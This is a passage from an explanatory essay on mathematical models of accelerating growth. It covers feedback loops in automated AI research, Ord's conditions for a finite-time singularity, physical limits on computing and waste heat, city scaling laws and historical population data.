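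They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better on existing machines.

Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on chips, which could relieve a shortage of computing power. But this loop requires physical construction, including power stations, so it is slower than the software loop. It also depends on the economy growing fast enough to pay for ever larger investments.

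### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop without deciding exactly how people, AI and experiments combine. They calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of people and computers stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a lower bar than an infinity, because it only requires the growth rate to rise as AI improves. It happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

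- the return to research, which is λ/β in Jones's equation
- the increase in research effort from more capable AI
- the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms

They put the first number at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, so the third number is 6.5. The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

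Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Surveyed Anthropic engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model gave no benefit, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that they seem to be strengthening.

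If L = C·A, as in the simple model, AI that is 1% more efficient supplies 1% more research effort. At 9% per point, it supplies just under 0.6% more.

Even that is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains come to only 2% to 4% per point. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so making engineers twice as productive does not double research effort.

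The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their remaining numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
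| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would still be too small. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is higher.

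Two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% figure is an average, and the latest points on the index have probably added more than the first ones did, because early AI tools barely helped researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of its measurements. The lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, a Claude model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

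The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

Most of these numbers measure how much researchers use AI, not how much faster AI improves as a result. Lines of code are a particularly poor proxy because a longer program is not necessarily better. A direct test would measure improvements in the algorithms.

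METR has tested automated research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. METR had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

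The speedrun is a hard test because earlier contestants had already found the easy improvements. But the loop has to work under the same conditions, because each generation of AI starts from the previous generation's best algorithms.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. This could happen without self-sustaining acceleration, as in the case with β = 0.8, where AI does all the research and growth still slows. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters for the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record.

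If the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. AI could speed up work on one part of the training process until another part became the bottleneck, or until it ran out of improvements. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast. The gains could also stay narrow. AI can check quickly whether a change makes training faster, but not whether it makes a model better at running a business. AI companies might therefore get rapidly improving algorithms while the world economy kept growing at about 3% a year.

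## Whether the form of the equation decides the answer

Most estimates of the feedback loop in AI research assume that progress depends on a power of the existing level, as in dA/dt = kA^r. In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that other equations for the feedback can grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. He also finds that a mathematical singularity becomes much harder to reach if the model includes the time each improvement takes.

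### Adding up the time to infinity

Ord replaces the power with a general function:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed at which A grows when it is at a given level. To find how long A takes to reach some height, divide the climb into small slices. A slice of height dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up the slices from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

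t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

A becomes infinite at t* if the total is finite, and never does if the total is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero as A grows, because A stops growing at any level where f is zero. In Dolgonosov's model of knowledge production, f is zero at the plateau, so the model cannot have a singularity, however strong its initial feedback.

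Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth. The total is 1, so A becomes infinite at t = 1. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, and the total has no limit.

The function A·log(A), where log is the natural logarithm, lies between these two. Starting from A = 2, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. Each is shorter than the one before, so A outgrows every exponential. But the times shrink so slowly that their total, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, eventually passes any number. A grows doubly exponentially, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially.

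Squaring the logarithm is enough to produce a singularity. The table shows how long A takes to reach various levels if it starts at 2.718, where its logarithm is 1.

| f(A) | 1,000 | One million | 10^100 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 12.8 | 229 | never |
| A·log(A) | 1.93 | 2.63 | 5.44 | never |
| A·log(A)² | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

With A·log(A), A passes 10^100 in less time than plain exponential growth takes to reach 1,000.

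Ord suggests that A·log(A) might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work. He notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003, partly because it avoids an infinity that a finite world could hardly produce. That amounts to choosing an equation for its conclusion, although Kurzweil also thought he saw doubly exponential growth in the historical data. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate each other's work or use up the easy ideas.

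A modeller who starts from a mechanism still has to choose the form of the equation. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, assume that new things are combinations of existing ones. M things can combine in 2^M − 1 ways, so if every combination is equally likely to succeed, M reaches infinity at a finite date. For historical milestones, they allow combinations of any size but make the larger ones less likely. For world population, they count only pairs, which gives an equation of the A² type. For United States patents, they count combinations of technology codes, the patent office's categories. The number of codes grew linearly until about 1980, which makes patents grow exponentially, without a singularity. Other modellers explained the same patent data by adding an ageing process that slows hyperbolic growth. In each case, the modellers already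 knew the shape of the curve and picked a version of the equation that produced it.

Data cannot fully settle the choice either, because the blow-up condition depends on how f behaves at levels that nobody has observed. Two functions can agree up to A = 1,000,000 but differ beyond that, so that one leads to a singularity and the other does not. A measured feedback exponent is therefore evidence for a singularity (if above 1) or against one (if below 1) only over the range measured. Ord adds that measurements of AI progress are too noisy to show which side of the border a process is on when it is close to it.

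Growth rates can keep rising without producing a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in the first year but would always stay finite. An economist who saw only the first three months and used the power-law equation might still expect a singularity.

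### Feedback that comes in rounds

Differential equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but engineers must finish building an AI system before it can help train its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl seems to rise smoothly, but if the two are 30 metres apart, the volume goes up in a step about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them.

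If the feedback comes in rounds, the equation becomes:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose f(A) = A², A starts at 1, and each round adds f(A) to A. The first values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each is roughly the square of the one before, so growth is doubly exponential. If each round takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at t = 1, whereas the solution to the differential equation dA/dt = A² with the same starting value goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

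Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, or has any minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however fast f grows.

Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity exactly when infinitely many generations take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity. He illustrates it with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years and that AI researchers, who run on those computers, then take over the work. Running twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, for a total of four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they allow no singularity.

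A large surplus on one condition cannot make up for a small deficit on the other. To show this, Ord compares two loops:

- In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, at t = 2.1. This loop has no singularity.
- In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds just 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity at about t = 101. One unit of time before that, A has gained only about 461.

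By any practical standard the first loop is far more explosive.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which depends on both how long a round lasts and how much it adds. In the sequence above, the step from 2 to 6 contains 1.6 doublings and the step from 42 to 1,806 contains 5.4. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. So even if the doubling time of AI capabilities kept falling, that would not show a singularity was coming.

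The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on the feedback loop. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around it, to months for better training methods, to decades for a new generation of chip-making machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly finds the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build new factories. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the slower ones do not advance. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, which is plausible, though he has no measured minimum. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

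If each round improves A by a constant percentage and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, and may be very fast. With a gain of 20% per round, A grows by 20% a year if rounds are yearly, about ninefold if they are monthly, and about 13,000-fold if they are weekly. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortened the rounds, continue for a while as a faster exponential, and finally flatten.

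The theorem also shows that Bellina and colleagues are wrong to argue that singularities appear only when modellers treat a step-by-step process as continuous. When they fit a continuous curve to Modis's milestones, it reaches infinity in about 2058. Their step-by-step version has milestones in 2045 and 2065, and they conclude from the later one that the concept of a singularity does not apply to this version. But each gap between milestones is only about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the gaps have a finite total. If the calculation continues, infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2103, which means the steps delay the singularity by about 45 years but do not remove it. Bellina and colleagues would be right if the gaps had a minimum length.

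### Simulations that miss an infinity

A simulation with a fixed time step is in effect a model with a fixed generation time, so it never produces an infinity, as the first section noted. The table shows how large the error can be for dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1 and using the simple stepping method from that section.

| Time step | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
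| 0.01 | 1.97 | 8.3 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 9.8 | 193 |
| True value | 2 | 10 | infinite |

A modeller who used only steps of 0.1 would see a smooth curve reach 6.1 and might report strong but manageable growth.

This method underestimates accelerating growth because it keeps using the growth rate from the start of each step, although the true rate rises during the step. Hoel and Meo (2026), in *A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs*, prove that it never overshoots the true solution if f rises with A. Cangiani, Georgoulis and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and blow-up detection for nonlinear evolution problems*, likewise note that it always underestimates solutions that blow up. A careless simulation of accelerating growth is therefore biased towards the conclusion that there is no singularity.

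As the step shrinks, the results at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 converge. At t = 1, however, they grow five- or sixfold each time the step becomes ten times shorter, which is a sign that they have no finite limit.

A second check is to plot 1/A. For dA/dt = A², it falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches zero at t = 1. For exponential growth, 1/A also approaches zero, but the curve flattens and never reaches it. The modeller therefore has to check whether 1/A would reach zero at a particular date, not just whether it is getting small. It also helps to rewrite the equation in terms of u = 1/A, because it becomes du/dt = −1, and time steps as large as 0.1 then give exactly the right date.

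Models of civilisation usually have several linked equations, so the integral and this substitution may both be hard to work out. For such systems, Hoel and Meo run the model until it passes a very high threshold, taking shorter steps as growth gets steeper, and use the time of that crossing to estimate when the singularity occurs. If A grows at the rate A², only 1/1,000 of a unit of time remains once A reaches 1,000. Cangiani and colleagues instead halve the step whenever the estimated error gets too large, and stop when they can no longer put a bound on the error.

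Both methods estimate the date of a singularity in equations that are known to have one. Deciding whether one exists is a separate problem, as Hoel and Meo point out, and a program crash doesn't prove that it does. With f(A) = A·log(A) and a start at 2.718, A passes the largest number that most software can store, about 10^308, at t = 6.6. The program then reports an infinity, although the solution stays finite at all times. Slow singularities are just as hard to recognise. With A·log(A)², the modeller would have to follow A up to about 10^43 to know the date to within 0.01 units of time. It is better to examine f directly where possible.

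Shrinking the time step is right only if the process is continuous. If the process happens in rounds, the step represents the generation time, and the modeller should base its length on evidence about the real process instead of making it as short as possible.

### What the quantity measures

Whether growth appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord notes that neither scale is obviously the natural one.

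Whether a model reaches infinity depends less on this choice. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm, although the logarithm may barely rise before then. In the continuous model that Bellina and colleagues fitted to Modis's milestones, both the rate of milestones and their total number become infinite in about 2058. Yet a year before that date, the model has produced fewer than nine new milestones since 1970.

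Some measures can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. A machine that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in 1,000 is 99.9% reliable. If a machine never fails, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, but its reliability is 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually.

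Modellers can also rule out a mathematical singularity through their choice of variable, whatever equation they use, if they track only a percentage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures capability as a share of tasks, which cannot exceed 100%, so only efficiency, the model's other variable, could become infinite.

### How long the continuous equations hold

Ord concludes that singular growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But few users of those models expect a real infinity, and Ord defends the models as approximations. A hyperbola can fit the early part of accelerating growth, just as an exponential fits the start of an S-curve. If A rises by many orders of magnitude before it levels off, the hyperbola may be accurate over a huge range of capabilities, even if only for a short time.

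The worked example in the first section, with r = 1.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, shows where the continuous approximation fails. If feedback came in yearly rounds, A would be 20 instead of 25 at year 80, and about 500 at year 100, when the continuous equation gives infinity. The approximation is accurate only while growth per round is small, and that growth rises from 2% at the start to about 9% at year 80 and 45% at year 100. With rounds of a few seconds, the continuous equation would stay accurate for much longer.

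Bellina and colleagues similarly accept continuous models as reliable only far from the date of the singularity. Dividing progress into distinct rounds is also an idealisation, because many teams work at once and one may use another's improvement the next day. Ord therefore grants that some loops have no clear generations. His objection is strong against the infinity itself but weaker against the acceleration that precedes it.

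Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. By that definition, any minimum generation time rules out an explosion, even if AI improves 13,000-fold a year. Ord's definition also includes growth that stays finite.

He warns that automated research could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made progress ten times faster, each year would bring as many advances as human researchers would make in a decade.

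## How high the physical limits are

Lahoz-Beltra, Dolgonosov and Modis all reason that growth must stop because resources are finite. As the first section noted, a ceiling excludes an infinite value, but it excludes very rapid growth only if it is low. Adding a ceiling to the r = 1.5 example from that section shows how low it must be:

dA/dt = 0.02·A^1.5·(1 − A/K)

A starts at 1 and, without the bracket, would become infinite in year 100. The bracket is the one from the logistic equation.

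With a ceiling of K = 10, growth fades early, and A rises only from 7 in year 90 to 7.9 in year 99. With K = 1,000,000, A at first grows almost exactly as it would with no ceiling, from 1 to 100 in about 90 years and then to about 10,000 in the next nine. It then climbs to 900,000 in about 13 months before levelling off.

| Ceiling K | Doubling time at the fastest point | A reaches half of K | A reaches 90% of K |
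|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 years | year 73 | year 114 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 years | year 98.2 | year 102.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 33 days | year 99.95 | year 100.08 |

The percentage growth rate peaks when A is a third of K, and the peak is proportional to the square root of K. Erdil and Besiroglu set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. For A to grow by that much in a year, K has to be above about 1,200 if growth starts at 2% a year, or about 500 if it starts at 3%. Anyone arguing from finite resources therefore has to estimate the ceiling, at least to within a factor of ten or so.

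The size of a stock doesn't give that number, because people can find substitutes and use less. The economist Julian Simon made this argument against scarcity forecasts such as those from World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) retells Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper, after inflation, between 1980 and 1990. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five prices fell and Ehrlich paid. If the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

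### The energy needed to compute

Energy is a better candidate for a hard limit, because physics sets a minimum cost for some kinds of computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k_B·T·ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that modern logic gates use 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much each time they switch.

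They also give a much bigger gap, about 5 × 10^19, for a language model that produces one token (a word or part of a word). That figure is a misleading measure of possible improvement because it compares the energy of the whole calculation with the minimum needed to erase the 12 or so bits in the answer. The model performs about 10^12 operations to find that answer, and on ordinary chips each of them erases bits too.

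Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. An AND gate erases information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that output. A reversible computer would keep enough information to reconstruct its inputs, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around the bound. By the paper's estimate, ordinary processors would reach the bound in 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years.

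Engineering limits will probably stop gains in chip efficiency before fundamental physical limits do. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips using CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors, can reach at most 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has since 2000, chips will reach this ceiling in the mid-2040s.

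Even then, each operation would use about 74,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. There are three main reasons:

- A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum to store a bit reliably.
- One operation switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors.
- The chip must also charge the wires that carry the signals, and making the wires thinner hardly reduces the energy this takes per centimetre.

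Ho and colleagues leave out reversible designs, which would need a very different kind of chip.

Estimates of the CMOS limit vary widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at around 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation and argues that progress is already flattening. Ho and colleagues' ceiling corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules per operation. Part of the difference may be due to precision, since calculating with longer numbers takes more energy.

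Arithmetic also accounts for a small part of the energy that computing uses. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), a 32-bit calculation on a recent type of chip takes 1.31 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes about 1,300. Engineers can reduce the energy needed to move data by keeping it closer to where the chip uses it.

The human brain shows that none of these limits keeps machines below the human level. It runs on about 20 watts, so the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025 would power 2.8 billion brains. Today's hardware may be far less efficient than a brain, but physics allows much better hardware. Litowitz and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 10^51 operations a second. By Ho and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's H100, a leading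 AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15.

Computing could grow a lot even with present technology. If chips became 200 times as efficient and data centres took 10% of the world's electricity instead of 1.7%, the world would have almost 1,200 times as much computing as 2023 chips could provide with today's power. In the worked example, explosive growth becomes possible at roughly this ceiling. Better algorithms would raise the ceiling further, because Landauer's bound limits how many bits a computer can erase per joule but not how useful the computation is.

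### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. This heat is part of Dolgonosov's "planetary barrier". *Save 2050* cites research which found that endless exponential growth in energy use could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable.

A rough calculation shows how high this limit is. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose 60-fold, the waste heat would equal 1% of the absorbed sunlight and warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, not counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour. A 600-fold rise would warm it by about 7 °C, which would be catastrophic. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would reach these levels in about 140 and 215 years.

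This is the best physical argument against explosive growth. If the economy needed energy in fixed proportion to its output, a ceiling of 600 in the worked example would limit peak growth to about 21% a year, below the 30% threshold. But output per unit of energy can rise. Solar power also adds much less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

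Lahoz-Beltra relied on T. J. Garrett's model of civilisation as a heat engine. Garrett proposes that the world's energy use is proportional to the sum of all its past economic output. Any further output adds to that sum, so if Garrett is right, the economy cannot keep producing unless its energy use keeps rising. A limit on heat would then also limit the economy. Greater efficiency would not help, because civilisation would use the savings to grow.

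Litowitz and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI, where cheaper tokens have increased demand so much that total energy use has risen. This often happens in young markets, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio for the whole economy. Garrett's evidence for such a ratio also involves a running total, which can hide a change in the underlying relation, as it did with von Foerster's formula.

Over the next few years, power stations, grid connections and chip factories matter more than these limits. AI used about 1.6% of United States electricity in 2024, and Litowitz and colleagues calculate that it could use 7.2% by 2028 on the highest projection. They conclude that chips rather than energy were the bottleneck in 2024, because people consumed far fewer tokens than AI's electricity could have produced. That doesn't follow, because AI systems had actually used that electricity, so the gap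 isn't evidence of spare power. More likely, the estimates are inaccurate or much of the electricity went on training and other work.

| Limit | Law of physics or present technology | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by a kilogram of matter | Law | About 10^51 a second |
| Landauer's bound | Law, but only for erasing bits | 10^3 to 10^6 times below the energy today's logic gates use |
| Waste heat | Law, though people choose how much warming to accept | About 60 times present energy use for 0.7 °C |
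| Efficiency of CMOS chips | Present technology | About 200 times the chips of 2023 |
| Power stations, grids and chip factories | Present technology and construction time | Rises as companies build |

### Cities that must innovate ever faster

Limits could also matter because growth itself becomes unstable. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes and fitted this relation:

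Y = Y0·N^β

N is a city's population, Y is something it has or produces, and Y0 is a constant. If β is above 1, larger cities have more Y per person.

| Quantity | Country and year | β |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 |
| Economic output | China, 2002 | 1.15 |
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 |
| Household electricity | Germany, 2002 | 1.00 |
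| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 |
| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 |

With β = 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 11% more per person. Bettencourt and colleagues then assume that a city spends its resources on maintaining its people, at a cost of R each per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each:

dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, the population levels off. If β is above 1, a city that produces more than it needs for upkeep reaches an infinite population at a finite date, while one that produces less shrinks until it collapses.

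They argue that a city will run short of resources before its population becomes infinite, and will then stagnate and collapse unless a major innovation resets the equation with new parameters. Each reset starts from a larger population N, so the next crisis comes sooner. The time available is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so with β = 1.15 it falls by 10% whenever the population doubles.

Resets therefore delay the singularity but do not prevent it. If the first cycle lasts 30 years and the population doubles in every cycle, the cycles last 30, 27, 24 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into about 300 years. Real innovations take some minimum time, so eventually one would arrive too late. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) extend the idea to whole civilisations and suggest that they either burn out this way or deliberately stop expanding.

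The collapse is an assumption, however. The equation has no resource that runs out, so nothing in it can push a growing city into decline. Another assumption is that a richer city turns its surplus into more people, although richer families now have fewer children. As evidence for the cycles, Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's bursts of accelerating growth have become shorter, but New York is only one city.

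The exponents themselves have drawn heavy criticism. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, reanalysed economic output in 366 American metropolitan areas. Population explains 96% of the variation in total output, but it would explain 94% even if output per person had nothing to do with city size, because more people produce more. City size explains only about a quarter of the variation in output per person. In the 133 areas with complete data, that effect disappears once the analysis accounts for the share of four specialised industries, such as finance.

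Shalizi also found that a logarithmic or logistic curve fits output per person about as well as the power law. Neither curve would produce a singularity. If output per person rises with the logarithm of population, the growth equation takes the form A·log(A), and its solution never reaches infinity. If output per person levels off, long-run growth is at most exponential. According to *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024), a published reply to Shalizi argued that the other curves fit well but no better than power laws, and accepted that they may be viable explanations. If so, the data cannot show whether the equation has a singularity.

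The results also depend on how city boundaries are drawn. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways. Most quantities rose in proportion to population whatever the boundaries. With one standard set of boundaries, patents rose faster than population among cities above 10,000 people, but the data for cities above 50,000 were also consistent with proportional growth.

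A further problem is that Bettencourt and colleagues use differences between cities at one date to predict how a single city changes over time. In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) compared how wages scale with population between cities and within them, using data from 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent was about 1.13 between cities, but the average within cities was between 4 and 5. Wages probably rose over those decades mostly for reasons unrelated to city size, and the fit includes that rise in the effect of population, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a singularity is closer.

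*Scaling trajectories of cities* partly supports Bettencourt and colleagues, because wages in Swedish urban areas rose faster than population as each area grew. But the rate again differed from the one found by comparing different cities, and the pattern was unreliable in areas with fewer than 75,000 people. Larger cities may well make people more productive, but the available data don't establish the exponent required for the growth equation.

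### A thousand years of collapse and recovery

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, put the exhaustion of resources into the equations themselves. They simulated ten futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, mainly to estimate how long a civilisation like ours would be detectable from other planets. In every active year, technology T and resources R change by fixed amounts:

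T(t+1) = T(t) + r

R(t+1) = R(t) − δ

Civilisation collapses when R reaches zero or when a random disaster strikes. Disasters have a fixed probability each year. After a collapse, civilisation loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times. Civilisation was active 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. It collapsed in every run in seven scenarios and never collapsed in two. In another, called Transhumanism, it avoided collapse in about two-thirds of the runs.

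The outcomes that Vartan (2026) reports as the simulation's findings in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse* follow almost directly from the inputs. The scenario Deus Ex Machina starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it must run out after about 692 years. The simulated average is 689. In six of the seven scenarios that always collapse, dividing resources by annual use gives a date before year 700. The seventh has enough resources for 1,600 years but a 0.5% chance of disaster every year, which leaves it less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000. The two scenarios that never collapse use no resources and face no disasters.

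The lowest activity share, 38%, is just as easy to reproduce. In Living with the Land, resources last 240 years, and civilisation then alternates between 100 dormant years and 24 active ones. This gives 384 active years in 1,000.

Blanco and colleagues took the growth rate of technology from an earlier set of scenarios and derived the other parameters from the stories behind each future, without measuring any of them. They state that the values governing collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They varied most of the values at random between runs, but varied the starting resources and the rate of resource use by only about 5%. The spread of the results is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the future is. The simulation is more useful for comparing policies within its own assumptions, where slower use of resources and fuller recovery after a collapse usually make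 the most difference.

The model does not test for a singularity, because its technology grows by a fixed amount each year and so cannot accelerate. Technology also has no effect on resources or disasters. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that linear growth is a significant simplification and that they leave out the emergence of post-biological intelligence. In Transhumanism, which they describe as a post-biological civilisation, a thousand years of uninterrupted progress raises technology by 30%.

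## How the models are tested against historical data

Unlike Blanco and colleagues, who took their parameters from imagined futures, modellers who forecast a date or a ceiling usually take theirs from historical data. They choose a proxy, collect its past values, and use a computer to find the parameters that bring a curve closest to those values. If the fit is good, they extend the curve into the future.

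Korotayev's and Makarenko's curves match their data nearly perfectly, but such a fit is easy to get. Almost any curve that rises through the right number of orders of magnitude will do the same, even if its proxy is poor or its data are guesses.

### Population and output that nobody counted

Nobody counted the world's population in ancient or medieval times, so long-run population series depend on reconstruction. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. He notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

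Early figures for world output are no more reliable, because economists calculate them from population estimates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes how Brad De Long built a series back to a million years BC by assuming a fixed relation between population growth and income per person. A modeller who fits curves to population and then to output, and finds them similar, has therefore tested many of the same guesses twice.

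Modest errors in these guesses can change the conclusion. Suppose population grew from 200 million in AD 1 to 450 million in 1500, or by 0.054% a year. If the true figure for AD 1 was 300 million, growth was only half as fast.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, showed in his exchange with Garfinkel how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on population estimates. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have multiplied by 13,000 before AD 1. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise before AD 1, which is much more plausible, and the evidence for acceleration between the invention of farming and 1500 largely disappears.

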